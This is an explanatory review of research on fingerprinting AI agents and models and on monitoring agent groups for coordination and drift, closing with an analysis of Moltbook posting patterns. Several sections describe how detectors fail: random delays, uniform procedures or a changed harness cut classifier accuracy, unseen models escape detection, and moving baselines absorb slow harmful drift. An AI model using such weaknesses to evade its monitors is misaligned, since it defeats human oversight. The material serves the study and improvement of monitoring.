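An obvious defence is to make the agent wait a random time between actions. When the researchers tried this, a classifier trained on sessions without delays became much less accurate, especially when the delays were longer. Retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, because it then relied more on where the agents clicked and which keys they pressed. Telling every agent to follow the same browsing procedure had a similar effect. In a test with four models, this cut the classifier's F1 score from 92% to 44%, and retraining raised it to 96%.

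Changing the harness lowered the classifier's score the most. With six models and two harnesses, it scored 80 to 83% when trained and tested on the same harness, but only 10 to 21% when trained on one and tested on the other, where chance was 17%. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 74 and 81%.

A classifier could fail on a new set of questions even when the website stayed the same. When trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on the other, a classifier scored 2% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 97% for a classifier trained on the same set it was tested on. These classifiers recognise a model doing a particular kind of job through particular software.

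Websites can also recognise the agent software. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, with 56 students on a purpose-built website. Some agents pasted text into a form all at once, and others typed it key by key. Some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. But behaviours like pasting probably come from the harness, so recognising Comet may not reveal which model it is using at the time.

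### A fifteenth model arrives

All the scores so far come from closed-set tests, in which every session belongs to a model the classifier was trained on. On a real website, sessions may also come from other models. A classifier trained on 14 models can only label a session from a fifteenth as one of those 14. Detecting that a session belongs to none of the known models is called open-set recognition.

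A classifier can give a high score to a session unlike anything in its training data, so rejecting sessions with a low winning score is not enough to catch unknown models. Suppose one known model usually pauses for 3 seconds between actions and another for 8, and the classifier's decision trees separate them at 5. A new model that pauses for 12 seconds falls on the slow side of every split, so the classifier attributes its sessions to the 8-second model as confidently as it does that model's own.

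Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out each model in turn and treating it as unknown. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen session from the unknown model as less familiar than one from a known model. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

Most models scored above 0.60, which is only modestly better than chance. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, which stood out in the closed-set test, scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four task sets. Its sessions looked more familiar than those of models the classifier had trained on. A trait like the 12-second pause may be responsible, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

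This is a serious weakness for anyone monitoring agents over months, because new models keep appearing. An agent confidently identified as Qwen may only be closer to Qwen than to any other model in the collection.

### Code with a signature on it

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, analysed 33,580 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five programming agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. An XGBoost classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, using 41 features such as description length, bullet-point use, the number of files changed and comment density.

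That average weights each agent by its number of contributions, and Codex made 65% of them. Weighting the five agents equally gives about 89%. The classifier scored 67% on Claude Code, which had only 458 contributions, and missed 43% of them.

Claude Code posed a further problem because the dataset identified its contributions by a line that the tool adds to its own commit messages, the notes that accompany each saved change. A classifier that detects this line is only recovering the label. A follow-up paper, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed such signatures, along with links and mentions of the tools' names. The F1 for Claude Code fell from 72% to 45% in a classifier that used only the text. The weighted average over all five agents fell only from 97% to 95%, so the others do seem to have real habits. Copilot, for instance, opened 97% of its contributions with a commit called "Initial plan".

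The signatures had also distorted measurements of those habits. The January study found that whether a commit message had multiple lines was the strongest clue to Codex, and wrongly concluded that Codex wrote unusually detailed messages. Codex's messages were short, and they stood out because automatic signature lines made the other agents' one-line messages look longer. After Ghaleb removed those lines, the share of Devin's messages with several lines dropped from 84% to 28%. An analyst who had used the original feature as a baseline could have mistaken a change in the signature for a change in how Devin writes.

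Fingerprints also become less reliable over time. In data covering about seven months, training on the earliest 70% of contributions and testing on the rest lowered the equally weighted F1 from 81% to 75%. Agents absent from the training data were easier to detect than in the browser study, with an average AUROC of 0.84. Ghaleb considers that good enough to choose contributions for a person to review, but not to decide who wrote them.

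### Name a random number

Some fingerprinting methods need only one-word answers. In *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026), Bruckner asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals, coin flips and similar choices. The study used ten such tasks in four languages, and most models did each one 30 times at the main setting. Collecting all the data cost about $34. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 strongly favoured 47.

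To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have no answer in common. If p and q are the shares of each answer for the two models, and m is the average of p and q, then

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Suppose one model always answers 42, and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. The average shares are 0.75 for 42 and 0.25 for 37. The first sum is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415, and the second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208. The distance is the average of the two sums, about 0.31.

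Over the full set of tasks, two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from different models 0.46 apart. With the cut-off set so that the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. It was less good at identifying a model's family. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. One Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 was closer to the Qwen models than to any Llama, apparently because heavy further training had overwritten the traits it inherited from Llama.

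The same model could also look different when different providers served it. In 10 of 34 comparisons between providers, two copies of one model differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models did.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) presents a method for identifying the exact model from its answers to questions such as "Name a smell". The method records how often each model gives each answer, then picks the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. If model A said "petrichor" in six of eight earlier replies and model B in one of eight, a new "petrichor" favours A by six to one. Three equally strong answers to different questions would favour A by 216 to one, if the answers are independent. With forty answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of tests.

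Parikh also found that adding an ordinary system prompt, such as one describing the model as a helpful assistant, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The fingerprint therefore depends on the system prompt as well as the weights.

In October 2026, Parikh used the method to audit 96 endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they advertised. The four exceptions are a good guide to what a mismatch can mean:

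| Advertised model | Looked like | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 | A different company's model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2, its predecessor | The right model with reasoning switched off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | A later Mistral model in two of three runs | Unresolved: a newer release or added instructions |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen in one run, Grok in two | Unresolved |

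The Maverick case is convincing because two other pieces of evidence agreed with the fingerprint. The endpoint identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and its billed token counts exactly matched Gemma 4's. The provider maintained that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. For Kimi, Parikh switched off reasoning at other K2.5 endpoints, and the three that gave usable answers then also had fingerprints that resembled K2's. Without these checks, the fingerprints would have shown only that neither endpoint matched its advertised model.

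### Same model, same instructions, same people?

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) treat identifying the base model and recognising the system prompt as separate tasks, because two chatbots can run on the same model and have nothing else in common. They had a "detective" chatbot hold ordinary conversations on 70 topics with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts, and collected 240,000 transcripts.

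A simple classifier using word patterns, punctuation and message length correctly identified the base model 98% of the time. But it only had to choose among six known models. Nobody can compile a list of every system prompt in use, so the researchers trained a language-processing network to compare two conversations and judge whether they came from the same agent. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five new ones. Whenever the agents in a test pair differed, they differed only in their prompts, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising the model.

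With one pair of conversations, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.77, which rose to 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. Prompts with similar meanings were hard to separate. In a related test with known prompts, a classifier could tell a prompt from its short summary 99% of the time but from a paraphrase less than 80%, which is reasonable because a good paraphrase is meant to produce the same behaviour.

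*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for recognising the whole configuration, meaning the exact weights, the system prompt and settings such as how random the output is. The method asks for random sequences of two symbols. Across 237 configurations of 25 models, it identified the right configuration 77% of the time from 32 replies. It again had difficulty with configurations it had not seen before. When these made up 10% of the total, it flagged 41% of them, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 checks, that would mean about 178 flags, 41 of them correct.

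Richardeau and colleagues also point out a trade-off between identifying a model and detecting changes in its behaviour. Many fingerprinting methods are meant to catch stolen models, so developers made them insensitive to changes in prompts and settings. LLMmap, one such method, generally identified a model as the original even after someone had removed its safety training. This helps owners find stolen copies, but it makes the method nearly useless for detecting changes in behaviour. A more sensitive method will detect those changes, but it will also react to every harmless adjustment.

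Identifying the operator, the person or organisation in charge, is even harder. White and colleagues tested their comparison on five airlines' customer-service chatbots and on accounts run by suspected scammers. The AUROC was 0.93 for the airlines, with up to 50 pieces of conversation combined, and 0.81 for the suspected scam accounts after removing repeated messages. The airline test was probably easier than the laboratory one, because different airlines' assistants may differ in their models and policies as well as their prompts. Outsiders did not know the true models or prompts, so "same" meant the same airline or account.

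The researchers treat a shared model and prompt as a good stand-in for a shared criminal organisation. This assumption seems too strong, because different gangs can buy the same script and a single gang can use several.

When few pairs of accounts share an agent, the method can produce far more false links than correct ones. Suppose 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 scam accounts share an agent. At the setting White and colleagues report for a single conversation per account, the method finds 37% of true matches and wrongly links 9.5% of the other pairs, which gives about 18 correct links and 466 false ones. With 50 conversations per account, it would give 38 correct links and about 358 false ones. An investigator would need other evidence, such as payment details, before treating any of those links as established.

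| If two labels share | They may still differ in |
|---|---|
| A model | Instructions, tools, memory and operator |
| A configuration | Memory, tasks and operator |
| An operator | Model, instructions and tools |

### Looking for learning with a fingerprint

Knowing that two labels share a model is useful mainly because it changes how much similarity to expect between them without any contact. Suppose 200 accounts on a forum start to phrase their posts in the same odd way, and fingerprints suggest that all 200 run on one model. The analyst should compare them with unrelated agents on that model, rather than with agents in general. If agents that have never visited the forum have picked up the phrase too, a model update explains it, and the 200 accounts needn't have learned anything from each other. They may belong to 200 different people and have no memory or channel in common, in which case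 sharing a model doesn't make them one system.

A stable fingerprint also gives the analyst a baseline, but a departure from it is hard to interpret. If an online shop's classifier has attributed one account's visits to GPT-5.4 for six weeks and then starts to attribute them to Gemini, the operator may have switched models. But a new harness, a rewritten instruction or a different kind of shopping could also have caused the classifier to misidentify the model, as the browser experiments show. Or the agent may have saved notes about the shop that now let it reach the right page in fewer clicks. Only this last change would count as learning by the agent during those six weeks, and it might look the same as the others in the shop's records. Retraining the classifier would restore its accuracy without explaining what had happened.

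A comparison group would help narrow down the cause. Every week, the shop could send in agents with the same model and harness but empty memories. If their fingerprint shifted on the same day as the old account's, the cause would probably be the model or its servers. If only the old account's fingerprint shifted, the likely causes would be its own instructions, tools, tasks or memory. Testing whether memory was the cause would require wiping it, which usually only the operator can do.

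Analysts can just as easily make the reverse mistake of taking an unchanged fingerprint to mean that the agent has learned nothing. An agent that has learned to avoid a certain seller may click, scroll and pause exactly as it did before. One-word questions sent straight to the model's endpoint would not reveal the change either, because they bypass the agent's notes. An unchanged fingerprint is decent evidence only that the model and the software around it are the same as last month.

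## Laboratory groups of agents: measuring coordination and raising alarms in time

A fingerprint describes one agent at a time, so detecting whether several agents are working together requires a measure of coordination. The best way to test such a measure, or an alarm meant to go off while a system is running, is on groups whose instructions and faults the researcher chose. The researcher then knows the right answer and can see which detectors fail, as several do in these laboratory tests. The tests can't show what is happening on a live network.

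### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game. In each round, ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. The only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low.

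Riedl gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60. Agents that all search the same way will go back and forth between the two. To win, some have to guess 5 while others guess 6, and nobody tells them which number to guess.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain: the agents got the rules and advice to search by halving the remaining range.
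- Persona: each agent also got an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who mentors refugees in coding.
- Theory of mind (the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think): each agent got a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so any difference in how the groups worked had to show up in the guesses themselves.

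### Information that only the pair carries

Riedl's tests rely on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For two quantities X and Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum covers every combination of values. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

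If we toss two fair coins, X₁ and X₂, we can define Y as "yes" when exactly one lands heads and "no" otherwise. This rule is called exclusive-or. The first coin alone doesn't help predict Y, because "yes" and "no" remain equally likely whichever way it lands. Each combination of X₁ and Y has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so I(X₁; Y) = 0, and the same holds for the second coin. But the two coins together determine Y. Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, compared with 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 if the pair and Y were unrelated. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit.

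That bit is synergy, information that the parts give only jointly. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

With exclusive-or, the whole bit is synergy. If two agents copy the same signal and Y is that signal, the whole bit is redundant, since either agent alone is enough to determine Y.

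Riedl and Rosas argue that a system is emergent only if it carries synergy about an outcome that matters for its task. This seems a reasonable minimum requirement, but synergy alone doesn't show that a behaviour was unplanned, because a programmer can write exclusive-or, which is synergistic, in one line.

The amount of synergy also depends on how the analyst defines redundancy. Suppose Y is "yes" only when both coins land heads. Together the coins carry 0.811 bits about Y, and each alone carries 0.311. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two coins' individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another definition, which Riedl and Rosas apply to the same example, leaves 0.311 bits of synergy.

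### Agents that only follow the same feedback

Ten agents that ignore one another can still look coordinated. If the target is 55 and each agent mechanically halves the range, all ten will guess 25, then 12, then 6, then 3 as the feedback comes in. Their guesses change in step because they all receive the same feedback.

To look past this, Riedl recorded whether each guess was high or low relative to an equal share of the target, and applied several tests. One asks whether two agents' current guesses jointly carry synergy about what the two will do next. Another, the practical criterion, uses the group's error V, the gap between its total and the target:

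I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent's guess now; V next)

A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next value better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. A negative score is inconclusive because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that has it. If ten agents each carry the same 0.1 bits, the formula subtracts 1 bit.

Riedl then compared the scores with several baselines. One shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the total but destroys any consistent roles. Another cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks. If the real games score higher than the reordered ones, the order of rounds matters, but it also matters for agents searching independently, since each guesses lower after "too high". So Riedl also simulated agents that halve the range mechanically without coordinating, subtracted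 their guesses from the real ones, and measured what was left. This last comparison is the most useful because it directly models the rival explanation, that the agents are searching independently.

### What each condition showed

On the practical criterion, only 3.5% of groups scored higher than reordered versions of their own games at the 5% level, which is fewer than expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups, the overall p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen if most groups score slightly high and very few score very high. The cause may be weak coordination in almost every group, or a small bias that affected all groups alike. Either way, the test is of little use for monitoring a single group, such as a live network like Moltbook.

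The test on pairs of agents found more. By that measure 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy. But the ranking changed when Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two. These are the p-values for synergy above the baseline:

| What Riedl subtracted first | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's steady trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
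| The behaviour of mechanical searchers | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl concludes that only the theory-of-mind groups coordinated in a way that shared feedback can't explain, and attributes their failure in the first row to sparse data. That may be right, but 0.025 is modest evidence when it is one of six results. The conclusion also reverses when the baseline changes, so the measure isn't yet reliable enough to settle a disputed case.

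There is firmer evidence that the current guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), while in the other two conditions they didn't. Adding a third agent to the best pair didn't improve the prediction, however, so the groups had become more predictable mainly because agents were aligned in pairs. Agents in these groups also differed more consistently from one another, some tending to guess high and others low.

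How far this counts as emergent depends on the prompt. Riedl instructed the theory-of-mind agents to adapt their guesses "to complement the group", but did not specify which agent should guess high. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so they caused the difference. But no condition included the instruction without the personas, so it is unclear whether the instruction would have worked alone.

### Coordinating without getting better

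A group can coordinate within one game without learning from it. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) tested this in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* by having groups of agents play ten games in a row, with all earlier rounds still in the agents' context. They compared the results with records of people playing the same games.

When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", human groups needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each successive game. For the language models, the average change ranged from 0.39 fewer rounds to 0.31 more, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Some people also learned to keep their guess fixed, which makes the task much easier for everyone else. In large groups given the exact size of the error, 19% of human players kept the same guess for an entire game, while no language model ever did.

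The models were DeepSeek-V3, a later DeepSeek version, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All are well behind current models, which may not show the same failure to improve, but the method will remain useful. An analyst who wants to show that a group has learned should look for improvement from one game to the next, because a high synergy score within a single game can't establish learning.

### How a short record creates synergy

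Suppose someone tosses three unrelated coins four times, and the first two land in each of their four possible combinations once. Each combination then appears with only one result for the third coin, so the first two seem to predict the third perfectly. Averaged over all the ways the third coin can land in those four tosses, the pair appears to carry 0.78 bits of information about it and each coin alone 0.28, although the true values are all zero.

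Short records inflate estimates of the information that sources carry jointly about a target more than estimates of what each source carries alone, and most of the excess is counted as synergy. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with simulated brain recordings. If each source has R categories, the target has S and there are N samples, the bias in synergy grows roughly as S × R²/N, while the bias in redundancy grows at most as S × R/N. In the brain data analysed in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026), correcting for bias reduced average synergy in one visual area from 73.4 bits to 23.6.

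Lorenz and colleagues found that their corrections work well when

N > 4 × S × R²

In Riedl's test on pairs, each guess has two categories and the pair's next move has four, so the test needs more than 64 rounds under the rule. With three categories per guess, it needs more than 324. About 23% of the games ended before round ten. Riedl took precautions, such as adding half a count to every cell of the table so that none was empty, and subtracting the scores of shuffled games. But any remaining bias would push every group's score in the same direction, so averaging over hundreds of groups wouldn't remove it.

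Riedl and Rosas sensibly suggest running the whole analysis on cases with known answers, including copying and exclusive-or, before trusting it on agents. It would also help to make the test records as short as the real ones, since a method that correctly detects exclusive-or in 10,000 rounds may still detect it falsely in ten.

### Alarms with a moving baseline

An operator who needs to step in while the agents are running can't rely on synergy measured after a game has ended. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposes an alarm that works during operation. It tracks about 15 measures, such as response time, cost and user feedback, and calculates how many standard deviations each is from its own recent average. It then combines these values into five scores, for efficiency, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact.

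Each score S has a moving baseline θ:

θ(t) = λ S(t) + (1 − λ) θ(t − 1)

With Shukla's default of λ = 0.25, the newest observation gets a quarter of the weight in the baseline. An alarm goes off when the score is too far from the baseline. Suppose the score normally stays at 0 and the largest allowed gap is 2. If the score jumps to 4 and stays there, the baseline rises to 1, then 1.75, then 2.31, and the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.25 to 1.69. The alarm goes off twice and then stops, even though the change is permanent.

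A second alarm looks at all the scores together, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how they usually vary together. For two scores a and b, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, with correlation r, it is

D² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

Suppose an agent's workload and costs normally rise together (r = 0.8). If both are 2 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 4.4, which is unremarkable. If workload is 2 above and cost is 2 below, D² is 40, far beyond the 1% threshold of 9.2 for two scores, even though neither score would look very odd by itself.

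Shukla tested the method on simulated workflows with deliberately added faults. For agents that drifted away from their goal, the results over ten runs were:

| Method | Average delay | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving baselines only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Joint distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Both combined | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

Combining the two seems sensible, but there are reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Shukla says the method saved 2.3 to 3.9 seconds compared with fixed thresholds across the types of fault, but the table implies 6.7 seconds for goal drift. At a setting that caught 95% of faults, the false-positive rate was 7.5%. Shukla also describes a live test on 8,400 events from an office assistant, in which two people had marked the anomalies, but gives no separate results for it. If 0.9% of those events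 had set off a false alarm, the operator would have had about 76 false alarms in two weeks.

### When the agents are supposed to learn

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied the choice of baseline for monitoring simulated groups of agents that share information. Some of the facts changed over time, and agents that updated their memories answered much more accurately than those that didn't. A monitor with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as these agents learned, while one with a moving baseline raised few. However, any lasting change becomes part of the moving baseline once the monitor's recent history contains only the new behaviour, and the monitor can miss harmful change that happens slowly.

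The fixed baseline's alarms are correct detections for an analyst who wants to know whether a system has learned something, although Helm and colleagues call them false because the agents were only doing their job. A moving baseline dates a sudden break well but is poor at showing that a behaviour has lasted, so an analyst should also keep a frozen record of the early period. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch all harmful drift.

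### Fast alarms and false ones

Frequent checks multiply false alarms here, as they did with the hosted chatbots. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how often false alarms occur by the average number of steps before one, which is 1/α if each step independently has a probability α of raising a false alarm. For an agent checked every minute to average one false alarm a month, α has to be about 1 in 43,000.

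*Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common method that compares a recent window with the baseline after every observation, at the 5% level each time. That method raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A method that accumulates evidence like a series of bets, as Leshin and colleagues' endpoint monitor does, kept false alarms to about 3% and still caught between 83% and 100% of the changes.

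Accumulating evidence also helps with small changes. A standard technique, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + z(t) − 0.5)

where z is the latest deviation in standard deviations. If a measure rises permanently by one standard deviation, C gains about 0.5 per check and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly ten checks. An alarm that waits for a single reading above 3 takes about 44. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies this technique to several streams of data from running agents.

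None of these statistics captures the meaning of what the agents wrote. A language model can assess it, but each reading requires a model call, so that study uses a model as a judge only after an alarm that needs little compute has gone off. Suppose 20 of a day's 10,000 conversations show a new behaviour, and the judge can read only 100. Reading at random finds 0.2 of the 20 on average. If the alarm flags 80% of the changed conversations and 2% of the others, 100 readings drawn from the flagged ones find about seven. The alarm misses four of the 20 changed conversations, which is a reason to use some of the 100 readings on conversations chosen at random from the full set.

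The judge may change too. If its vendor updates it, the agents' scores can fall even though the agents haven't changed. *Who Drifted* therefore monitors the judge separately on a stream of anchor items.

### Faults that nobody scheduled

In tests like Shukla's, the researcher chooses which faults to simulate. Shukla simulated goal drift, safety violations, loss of user trust and sudden rises in cost. A habit that spreads between agents through a shared file might not affect any of the five scores, so a good result on the simulated faults is weak evidence that the method would catch it.

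Changes can be hard to detect even when researchers know when they happened. In one test in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which monitored groups of agents trained by trial and error, the detector flagged the change in only one of three runs, and long after it had happened. More sensitive settings raised alarms earlier but also produced many more false alarms before the change. Detection was even worse in one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), where the best detector caught 6.7% of the changes with false alarms held to 5%, hardly more than it would have caught by chance.

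Some of that study's detectors were broken. One never raised an alarm because its code left out part of a formula. Another couldn't raise one before turn 40 of a conversation, though the first scheduled change came at turn 34. Such mistakes are easy to spot when the time of the change is known. On a live network, operators can't tell a broken detector from one that has had nothing to detect, unless they make a harmless change now and then to check that the detector raises an alarm.

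In the same study, the baseline conversations were supposed to stay stable but deteriorated on their own, so in most configurations no threshold for the study's main measure could keep false alarms to 5%. Shukla advises setting thresholds during a quiet period of normal operation, but a network that has been growing and changing since it opened may never have had such a period.

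## Moltbook: was an AI society emerging, or were people and instructions behind it

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in the last week of January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote while people watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some discussed their own consciousness or declared humanity obsolete. Others founded Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans, and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by spring the site had over 200,000 verified agents and a new owner, Meta.

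If the agents had picked up these habits from one another, Moltbook would be a very large case of emergent learning. But people might have written the posts or told their agents what to write, the site's instructions might have prompted the posts, or the agents' language models might produce such text in any setting.

Doubts about the agents' independence began when researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. It listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. The same flaw let people post as any agent, 404 Media found. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

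A single automated request was enough to register an agent on Moltbook, so one person could create thousands of agents that never posted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,916 owners' accounts on X and found that almost every one had exactly one agent. This finding and the count of 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents can both be right if most of the 1.5 million were empty registrations. The ratio of agents to owners shows that the headline number was inflated, but not who wrote the posts.

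### A clock inside every agent

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and wakes it on a schedule called the heartbeat. Each time it wakes, the agent reads the feed and decides whether to post or comment. Moltbook's instructions originally set a minimum of four hours between visits.

Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would break the rhythm. This is a behavioural fingerprint too, but unlike those based on clicks or text it is meant to reveal a person's involvement and not the model. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

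CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4, but their CoV is 1.30.

Li collected 226,938 posts from the first fourteen days and calculated the CoV for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts:

| CoV | Li's reading | Agents | Share |
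|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The other 82% of agents had posted too little to classify.

### Regular agents that fail the test

Moltbook went offline after the database leak, for about 44 hours according to Li. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except during the shutdown, and its record has 19 gaps of four hours and one of 44. The mean gap is 6 hours and the standard deviation is about 8.7. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a score of 1.45, so the agent counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, which are probably duplicate submissions, but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If the 44-hour gap was left in, even an agent that posted every four hours for the rest of the fourteen days would score 1.02.

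Agents that posted only before or only after the shutdown would have no such gap and would be much more likely to count as autonomous. Consistent with this, 47.9% of agents counted as autonomous from 3 to 6 February, just after the site came back, compared with 15.3% over the full period. Li's explanation, that a longer record reveals irregularity that a short one hides, is also plausible. Li has published the code and derived data, so others could repeat the calculation without the gap.

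An agent may also skip a wake-up because it has nothing to post. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its wake-ups, its score over a long record is

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on one wake-up in ten scores 0.95, which is in the unclear range, but in a short record chance could easily push the score above 1. An agent has to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to score below 0.5. Technical problems also make posting less regular. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook on a fixed 20-minute schedule, and some sessions produced nothing visible because the agent had hit a posting limit or failed the verification puzzle that the site used by then.

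Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the change in archived instructions. An agent with ten four-hour gaps and 90 half-hour gaps would score 1.24 even though it never missed a wake-up.

Irregular timing can even be a sign of automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running in March. These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by idle periods. One carried out 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and called anything from 0.7 upwards irregular.

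A steady rhythm also doesn't rule out human influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write the files that specify what an agent should believe and which topics it should discuss. An agent can follow those instructions on schedule every four hours.

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no list of agents known to be under a person's direct control, so Li mainly used the shutdown to check the method. The shutdown looked like a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some parts of a system and so allows a comparison. The site had cancelled every agent's access key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-run agents returned first.

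The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that Li gives elsewhere for irregular agents. Using the higher figure cuts the difference from about 51 percentage points to 33. The method could also have produced much of the remaining difference. An agent that posted before the shutdown and returned straight afterwards has a long gap in its record, which raises its CoV, while agents that left for good or joined later have no such gap. The early returners would therefore look irregular even if nobody had prompted them.

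The theory's prediction is also unclear. Li says in one passage that human-run agents came back first and in another that heartbeat-driven agents did, and counts both results as support, so the order of return is weak evidence for the theory. Every agent also needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return mainly shows that the owner was paying attention.

Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. Li's timestamps run from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, almost 68 hours. Li's introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would make the outage 44 hours if it began at the same time of day. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on 1 and 2 February, when the site was supposedly down for most of the time.

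Other evidence of human influence did not make up for this. Li looked for promotional wording, signs that an agent had just completed an assigned task, and forced talk about being an AI. These had almost no association with irregular timing (Cramér's V was 0.04, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for perfect). The association was equally weak for the characteristics of the owners' accounts.

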